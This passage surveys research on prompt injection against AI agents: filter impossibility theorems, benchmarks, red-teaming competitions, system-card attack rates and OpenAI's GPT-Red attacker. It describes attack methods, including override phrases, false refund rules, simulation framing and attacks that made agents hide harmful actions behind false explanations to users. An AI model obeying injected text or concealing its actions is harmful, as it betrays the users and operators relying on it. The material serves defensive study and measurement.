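A filter outside the model might catch what training misses, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably judge text by its meaning when the text may describe a computer program. They rely on Rice's theorem (Rice, 1953), under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

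No algorithm can perfectly detect forbidden behaviour in every program. Suppose one could. If a forbidden action were added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program would behave badly only if the harmless part finished. The detector would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Rice's theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a filter that judges every program correctly. A filter that rejects whatever it can't verify would never pass a forbidden program, though it would reject many useful ones.

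Glukhov and colleagues offer a second result for answers of limited length. If the model can put its answer into any cipher the user knows, and the filter sees only the enciphered answer, then any permitted answer might stand for a forbidden one. A filter that judges answers by their meaning must then block all of them or none. The result depends on the model being able to apply any cipher correctly. They also say that it does not apply to filters that examine the user's request together with the answer.

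In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove a different limit. For some models, certain harmful prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but so slow to solve that the model has time to solve them and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues concede that the behaviour of the models they construct is contrived, but point out that contrived flaws have turned into real ones, such as the flaw behind a theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum users in 2016. Their theorem is a good reason not to rely on a small, fast filter to guard a much more powerful model, though it isn't evidence that any model now on sale has this flaw.

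*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model cannot do three things at once: give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged and make every result safe. For example, suppose prompts lie along a line on which risk rises from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as safe. The software must leave prompts at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt doesn't count as safe.

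A computer has checked this proof. But a prompt exactly at the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, and a developer could set the threshold lower. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that risk rises more steeply near the threshold than the rewriting can reduce it. Their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with this problem. However, the theorem doesn't cover a classifier that blocks prompts outright, because such a classifier can treat two nearly identical prompts completely differently. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, output filters and human review.

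### Worst cases and practice

None of these theorems gives the success rate of an ordinary attack. A prompt that defeats a model may exist and still be very hard to find. Repetition matters too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (*p*), a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Defenders can lower *p* through training and the number of attempts (*n*) through monitoring. Monitoring can help because attackers usually have to refine an attack and, as David C notes, their failed tool calls may reveal them.

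*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge that Fernando Irarrázaval ran with an OpenClaw agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.6. People emailed the agent to try to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. But future attackers may be more skilled than the people who entered. Willison wrote in 2025 that attackers could "easily" trick an agent meeting the three conditions, but now thinks training has made these attacks much harder. Willison still advises against using such an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

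The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed Anthropic's test results for Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He wrote that preventing the attack is "impossible in the general case" but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". Falling attack success rates in developers' tests support the second claim, but the first is stronger than the theorems support. One reader objected that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks, and that other architectures might not have the weakness. Pant and colleagues' list of exceptions supports the point about architectures. It is safer to say that nobody has shown how to guarantee that a current model, on its own, will resist every injection.

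A limit on the model need not apply to the system around it. Suppose ordinary software lets an assistant send email only to addresses the user has typed in. Wolf and colleagues' theorem may imply that some prompt will make the model write a tool call to email another address, but the software will block it. Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which separate software decides what the model's tools may do. Glukhov and colleagues recommend controlling access according to which users and sources are trustworthy.

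Pant and colleagues compare the problem to buffer overflows, an older kind of attack in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code. Engineers took about three decades to contain those attacks by combining several measures, including hardware that blocks data from running as code and programming languages that prevent the error. A rule about email addresses is likewise only one measure. It stops messages to strangers, but not messages to permitted addresses that the user wouldn't want sent. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

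## Experiments with benchmarks and public competitions

The theorems don't determine how often attacks succeed, so researchers measure success rates by attacking test systems. In some experiments software runs the attacks, and in others people compete for prizes by writing them. Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%. Some of this variation comes from real differences between models, but much of it comes from what the experimenters let the attacker do and how they counted the results.

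### How a hijacking experiment is built

An experiment on indirect prompt injection needs a user's task, a place in the agent's data where an attacker can write, a harmful goal, and a check of whether the agent carried out that goal. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined these parts in a form that researchers still use. It simulates an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack, all filled with invented emails, accounts and bookings.

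A user task might be to count the day's appointments or to pay a bill stored in a file. The simulated data contain placeholders where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email, and the software puts the attacker's text there before the agent starts. The attacker's goal might be to move money to a stranger's account. When the agent stops, a short program checks the simulated world, for example by looking for the transfer in the bank's records. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

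The software pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal in that environment. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which makes 144 cases, and the four environments together have 629. Each case counts as one attempt in the attack success rate. A separate program checks whether the agent also did what the user asked, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack.

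*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and simpler benchmark, combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. In one, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test supplies the review as if the agent had already made the right tool call, then records what the agent does next. This makes the test inexpensive to run, but it leaves out the planning and the many steps a real agent goes through before and after it reads the attacker's text.

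GPT-4 followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of the InjecAgent benchmark's test cases, and in 47% when Zhan and colleagues added a standard override phrase before the instruction. The same phrase lowered the rate for Anthropic's Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. In the cases that involved stealing data, GPT-4 fetched the private data about a third of the time, and when it did, it almost always went on to send the data to the attacker.

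In AgentDojo, more capable models were easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to weak models often accepting the attacker's instruction and then failing to carry it out. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Attacks on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases. One travel goal never succeeded because it required the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one, which counted as a failure. The average for the whole benchmark therefore depends on how many easy and hard goals it happens to include.

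The choice of judge also changes the measured success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark, a language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks had compromised the agent, while a programmed check put the figure at 15.4%. A program can miss harm that comes about in an unexpected way, but a language model can mistake an agent's stated intention for a completed action. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) measured the second kind of error in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. They had GPT-5-mini predict from an agent's first response whether an attack would succeed, and compared its predictions with the results of AgentDojo's programmed checks. GPT-5-mini missed no successes, but only about half of the successes it predicted against a small open model were real, and fewer than a third of those it predicted against GPT-5 were.

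### Attacks written by software

AgentDojo came with a few fixed attacks but was designed for others to add more. A fixed attack can make a model look safer than it is, since a real attacker whose first attempt fails can try something else. Hofer and colleagues tested how much better attacks work when software revises them. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's environments, which gave 80 pairs in total.

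Researchers compared two methods borrowed from research on jailbreaks. One needs the target agent's weights, and uses them to calculate which tokens to change. The other only needs to send the agent inputs and observe its responses. In this second method, a language model writes an attack, another model scores the agent's response, and the first model uses the score to revise the attack.

The method that used only queries succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, while the method that used the weights succeeded about 24% of the time. This is surprising, because having the weights should help. But when Hofer and colleagues replaced the calculation based on the weights with random changes, the attack did about as well, so the weights had provided little useful guidance. Their computing budget was modest, and a longer search might make better use of the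 weights.

GPT-5 was much harder to attack, and the best methods succeeded in fewer than 5% of trials. Hofer and colleagues ran each search four times and counted how many of the 80 pairs they had broken at least once. Attacks written for one task broke about 14% of the pairs. Attacks meant to work on many tasks broke 30%, but less reliably, so their average success rate was nearly the same (4.7% against 4.5%).

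The model that wrote the attacks also made a large difference. Attacks meant for many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of trials when GPT-5-mini wrote them and in 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote them. A success rate published today may therefore be too low next year, even if the tested model stays the same, because attackers will have better models to help them.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) used a larger version of AgentDojo to compare fixed attacks on newer models with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to a particular target. Against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, a fixed attack broke 10.4% of 949 cases, and an adaptive attack by software that could make up to 601 attempts per case broke 68.2%. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed attack broke four of 97 cases and the adaptive attack six. The fixed attack alone would have suggested that the two models were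 fairly similar. The paper did not test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per case would have cost too much.

### Attacks that tamper with the task

In most of these tests, the attacker tries to give the agent a new job. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that corrupt the job the agent is already doing. In one case, a marketplace's agent must settle a dispute about a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives the refund as $1,074.99. If the attack works, the agent uses the right tool to pay the right person, but it pays the wrong amount.

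Zhang and colleagues define an attack by who has the authority to settle a question, because the buyer's evidence can be an attack without containing a command. Text is an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In this case, the buyer has no right to set the refund. But if the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason from the buyer would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that.

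The benchmark has 90 cases, set in a company's office, an open-source software project and a marketplace. For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote up to six kinds of attack, all aimed at the same harmful result. The table shows the average success rate of each kind across five models with no added defence.

| What the attacker's text does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Invents a rule that the agent should follow | 21.2% |
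| Claims that some options are unavailable | 19.0% |
| Misstates the current facts | 18.6% |
| States the result the attacker wants | 15.0% |
| Predicts a false consequence | 13.7% |
| Gives a figure a false meaning | 12.4% |

Across all attacks, including some that combined several kinds, the average success rate was 17.0%. The most resistant model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 11.1%, and the least resistant was DeepSeek V3.1 at 23.2%. Direct attacks, which stated the wanted result outright, were the most similar to those in older benchmarks, but three of the five alternatives worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to point out the attempted manipulation when the attack was direct. One defence the researchers tried stopped most of the direct attacks but let through many more of those that misstated facts.

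These rates could be higher in ordinary use, because every request in the benchmark names the record or procedure that should settle the matter. Real users often won't, which would give an agent less reason to reject a false claim. The rates could also be lower, because the benchmark always pairs the attack with a task that depends on the targeted decision, and a real buyer who plants a false refund rule can't be sure that the agent will get such a task.

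*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that write compliance documents. Plain attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never worked, and attempts to make it leak data worked 2% of the time. But the average success rate across all kinds of attack was 10.7%, so some other kinds must have worked much more often. The model would have scored perfectly on a test made up only of plain overrides. Against three small open models, the average success rate was above 83%.

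### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

In public competitions, people carry out the attacks instead of software, and prizes give them a reason to keep trying. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for a share of $171,800. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) published the attack success rate for each model, which ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

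*Current State of AI Agent Security* summarises a talk by Zou, one of the organisers, and gives a success rate of 100%. That figure is also correct, because it is the share of scenarios in which every model failed at least once, while 1.47% is the share of attempts that succeeded.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' full analysis of the competition, reports success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% overall. The organisers probably calculated these rates from only the attempts that participants submitted for judging, since the 62,000 successes would be just 3.4% of all 1.8 million attempts. Indirect attacks may have been several times as effective as direct ones, but Gray Swan assigned different scenarios to the two kinds, which could account for some of the gap.

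The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack broke a model's rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. The attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results apply to an attacker with a collection of proven attacks rather than to a beginner.

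### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large competition for agents, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only indirect attacks. One of its scenarios was the email assistant that hid an urgent message. Dziemian and colleagues had 464 people compete for $40,000 over three weeks by attacking 13 models. The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used ordinary tools for tasks such as shopping, health care or controlling devices at home. In another 15, a coding agent worked on a software project, and in the remaining eight the agent operated a computer by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round, so the main results cover the other 37. The website hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, which made it harder for people to concentrate on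 a model they expected to be weak.

#### Concealment

Unlike earlier benchmarks, the competition required attackers to hide what they had done. In 32 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program approved the agent's action and a language model approved its visible reply. The language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to pass a threshold of 7. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

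The figures for individual models show how much this requirement lowers the success rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report that it passed both checks 53% of the time. This must mean 53% of those harmful actions, since 53% of 16% is the published success rate of 8.5%. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 24%, so its published success rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate.

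Whether the other three quarters of those cases matter depends on the action. If an assistant marks a message as read and tells the user, the user can still open it, but telling the user that a confidential file went to a stranger doesn't bring the file back. A company worried about irreversible actions should therefore look at the rate of harmful actions rather than the rate of concealed ones.

#### Differences between models and settings

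Attackers succeeded against all 13 models, but the models differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest and Claude Opus 4.5 the strongest.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Success rate with ordinary tools | 8.9% | 0.6% |
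| Success rate when operating a computer | 16.2% | 1.1% |

Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents with ordinary tools, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues write that every model except Claude Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when using ordinary tools, but in their figures, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded nearly twice as often when it operated a computer as when it used tools.

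The low rate for coding may not mean that coding agents are safer. The coding scenarios began with transcripts of real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the real transcripts looked more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, part of the difference comes from how the scenarios were written, and the more artificial scenarios may exaggerate how vulnerable agents are in real use.

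### Why 0.5% and 13 of 37 describe the same model

Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attack attempts. The roughly 60 successful attacks occurred in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%).

A simple calculation shows what the pair of figures adds. Suppose participants had spread their attempts evenly, which gives about 324 per scenario, and suppose every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a given scenario would be

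1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%.

About 30 of the 37 scenarios should then have been broken, but only 13 were. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that the model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, making those much easier to break than the average implies and the others much harder.

The 24 unbroken scenarios aren't necessarily safe. Even if nobody succeeds in 324 attempts, the true chance of success could be almost 1% per attempt. More attempts can only raise the number of broken scenarios, and attackers showed little sign of running out of ideas. For every model, the number of successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

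The share of attempts that succeed indicates how likely a single attack is to work. A company that plans to use an agent for one particular job, and expects persistent attackers, needs to know whether any attack on that job has succeeded. Two models with the same share of successful attempts can differ greatly on that point, as Hofer and colleagues' comparison of attacks on GPT-5 also showed.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

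After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The share that succeeded was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 45% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once.

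Whether an attack worked on other models depended strongly on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped to plan the analysis, also highlights this asymmetry. The 2025 competition produced the same pattern.

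Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on cruder tricks. Selection may also help explain why attacks that beat strong models tend to work on weaker ones. Only the most effective attacks get past a strong model, so they would probably beat weaker models even if the models shared no particular flaw. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on another model, which would make attacks appear to transfer more than they otherwise would.

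A group of 63 almost identical attacks, all by one participant, is better evidence that models share a flaw. Each attack presented the conversation to the model as a simulation. With small changes, the attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Companies that use different models may therefore be vulnerable to the same attack, and switching supplier might not protect them.

This means that practising on a free open model is poor preparation for attacking a strong commercial one. Hofer and colleagues found the same with their weight-based attacks. Attacks developed on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, an attacker who can pay for access to the strong model can practise on that instead, at the risk that the provider notices.

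Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models, although attacks on the strongest models worked again at least half the time. The competition judged each attack only once per model, so some of the recorded successes were partly luck, and some of the failed attacks might have worked on another try.

### Capability and robustness

The competition offers only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attackers' success rate against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that resistance rises perfectly in line with capability and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With only 13 models, a correlation this weak could easily arise by chance. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with correlations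 from about −0.7 to +0.3, so they don't rule out a fairly strong link either.

Individual comparisons suggest that training matters more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. These models presumably had similar training, which makes the comparison fairer, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

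The 2025 competition also showed little consistent connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. AgentDojo, by contrast, found that more capable models were easier to attack, and explained that weaker models failed to carry out the attacker's task. That explanation would matter less once nearly every model tested can use tools competently.

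CAISI concludes that comparative security tests can help people choose a model for an agent. A general capability score is a poor substitute because it would not have distinguished Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kimi K2.

### What "upper bound" means here

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for a single turn because the competitors could read the conversation and knew which action to trigger. They could also see which tools the agent had already used, and they knew details such as the identifier of a particular email.

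It is unclear how much such knowledge helps. In AgentDojo, adding the correct names of the user and the model to an attack on GPT-4o raised its success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. The competitors may therefore have benefited mainly from avoiding such mistakes.

The organisers also asked providers to switch off the filters that normally check inputs and outputs, and they ran most models without extended reasoning to keep the comparison fair to models that lack it. Kimi K2 was the only model they tested both ways, and 30% of the collected attacks succeeded against it with reasoning, compared with 35% without. A finished product with its filters and reasoning switched on might therefore resist more attacks than the published rates suggest.

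Other features of the design made the attacker's work harder. Each attack was one piece of text in one place, and the agent had one turn to act on it. Attackers could not adjust an attack mid-conversation, spread it over several documents or plant something in an agent's memory for later. The organisers chose the harmful action, whereas a real attacker can choose the one the agent is most likely to take. Effort was also limited. About 50 people accounted for some 88% of the activity, and the prizes were small compared with what a criminal might gain from a company's bank account.

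The rates are therefore better read as the results of a well-informed attacker with limited time and one chance per conversation than as an upper limit on what any attacker could achieve. Damianakis and Psounis similarly describe their own test as one that favours the attacker but doesn't establish the most that attackers outside its scope could do.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that even a low attack success rate is a serious risk when agents process thousands of emails and web pages a day. But a rate of 0.5% means that 0.5% of attacks succeed, so the risk is serious only if enough of those emails and pages contain attacks.

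The attacks will also become dated. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter, because developers can train their models against known attacks, after which the scores mean little. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already use the arena's benchmark in their reports, and Anthropic and Google rerun a fixed set of attacks from the competition. A low score on the fixed set shows that a new model resists attacks written for older models, but an attacker who studies the new model may still find others that work.

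## Developers' tests of their own models

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document describing how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for prompt injection by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards used. Developers can start testing before release and can attack their strongest models hundreds of times per scenario, which academic researchers often can't afford. A weakness of these tests is that the company choosing them also wants to sell the model.

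### Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covers one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted customers can use it directly. Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests on Fable 5.1 because most people will use that version.

Gray Swan ran one of the tests with attacks from its public competitions. It chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios in which the harmful action can't be undone, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The results are estimates of the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

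| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

In Anthropic's breakdown, which adds up to 7,124 test runs, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only five times, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, a standard calculation puts the true rate for this set of attacks between about 0.02% and 0.16%. Opus 5's rate is well above that range, so Fable 5.1 probably does resist these attacks better. But a test of this size could hardly detect the improvement if the next model halved Fable 5.1's rate.

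The risk also depended on the kind of task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its screen, as it would to use a company's accounting software, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for ordinary tools.

Separate classifiers screen Fable 5.1's work for hacking and dangerous biology, and when one blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This happened in 23% of the test's runs and in roughly half of those that involved coding. Anthropic concludes that these fallbacks did not make the system easier to hijack on this benchmark, because attackers succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. One success is too few to settle the question, because if Opus 4.8's true rate were twice Fable 5.1's, 1,653 runs would still produce at most one success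 about 30% of the time.

### A coding test with the opposite ranking

A second test used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against the older Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and at least once in seven scenarios. Shade therefore hijacked Fable 5.1 about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, although Fable 5.1 had the best score on another benchmark.

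Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published less than six weeks earlier, gave much lower rates on what looks like the same test. The table compares the two cards' rates for models that used thinking, Anthropic's term for writing out reasoning before acting.

| Model | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 scenarios | 0.3%, 7 of 40 scenarios |
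| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July) or Fable 5 (September) | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are again the same model with different safeguards, so the model's measured rate rose about twentyfold even though the model didn't change. The most likely cause is the fallback to Opus 4.8, which was far easier to hijack in July and which Anthropic first included in these tests in September. Sonnet 5's stable score fits this explanation, since Anthropic does not list Sonnet 5 among the models it tested with fallbacks on Gray Swan's other benchmark.

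Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 with thinking would not fully explain the rate. In July, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on that model, so the rate should have stayed below 9% even if every request had gone to it. Without thinking, the figure was 17.44%. The model may have answered without thinking after a fallback, or the requests that triggered the classifiers may also have been the easiest to attack. If fallbacks are the cause, a safeguard against one kind of misuse has made the product more vulnerable to another. Customers would be exposed to the higher rate unless other protections caught the attacks.

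Gray Swan also found that some of its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. In July, turning thinking off seemed to make Opus 5 slightly safer in coding (0.41% against 0.56%), but in the corrected September results it made the model less safe (3.61% against 2.68%). Outside readers could not easily have spotted the error from the published table.

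### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6

The July card also compared Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0% against Opus 5, 20.0% against Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% against the other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, at 16.5%.

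Anthropic then tested its models against attackers who had more freedom. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 when the model operated a computer with thinking on, down from 7.14% against Opus 4.8. All of the successes against Opus 5 came in a single scenario out of 14.

For web browsing, Anthropic built 129 test environments and allowed ten attempts in each. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 with thinking, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 did best again, at 0.93%. Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode, combine a filter on incoming tool results with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With them switched on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in each setting.

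Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but the attacks may not have been adapted to much of what they were tested against. According to the September card, Anthropic took the attacks from its testing of Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models. A score of zero against such attacks is encouraging, but an attacker who could practise against auto mode itself might do better.

The Mythos 5 results also show how much a summary can leave out. The summary of Anthropic's Mythos 5 system card highlighted the model's score on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, the best yet seen. That score is consistent with attackers breaking 71 of the 129 browser environments when the safeguards were off. The summary also described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 on agent safety, which the browser results support. But a reader who remembered only the record score would have no reason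 to expect a failure rate near 30% on another task.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has also used automated attackers to train the models they attack. Its paper *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's behaviour and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A varied group of defender models trained alongside it.

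Each exercise specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what would count as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward if it caused a valid failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could have scored well by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red's old attacks stopped earning rewards, so it had to find new ones.

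By the end of its training, OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red could break nearly every model the company tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions had helped train every production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI spent as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind, and keeps it inside the company so that outsiders can't use it to attack models.

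### How good an attacker GPT-Red is

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in its own copy of the indirect injection arena that Dziemian and colleagues had run. Both wrote attacks against GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

The gap is large enough that GPT-Red is very probably the better attacker under those conditions. It is hard to judge how much better, because OpenAI reports how many scenarios each side broke but not how many attempts each made. An attacker who tries more often will break more scenarios, even with attacks of the same quality. Software can also keep trying long after a person would have given up, which is a real advantage but not the same as writing better attacks.

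OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated version, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

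The attacks carried over from a simulation to a live agent, even though GPT-Red had incomplete information about the agent's design. This answers one objection to laboratory tests. An outside criminal would usually have less to work with, lacking both the description and a close copy to practise on. The test also covered only one machine, so it doesn't show how many other agents would be vulnerable. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards for the machine were in testing when it published.

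In another trial, GPT-Red tried to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leak sensitive data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. It succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had only instructed to act as an attacker. Codex ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the trial is better evidence that GPT-Red's special training helped than that Codex is easy to attack.

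### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct attacks, it failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. One family of attacks, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked whether the new model had become safer merely by refusing more or doing less, and found no loss of ordinary ability.

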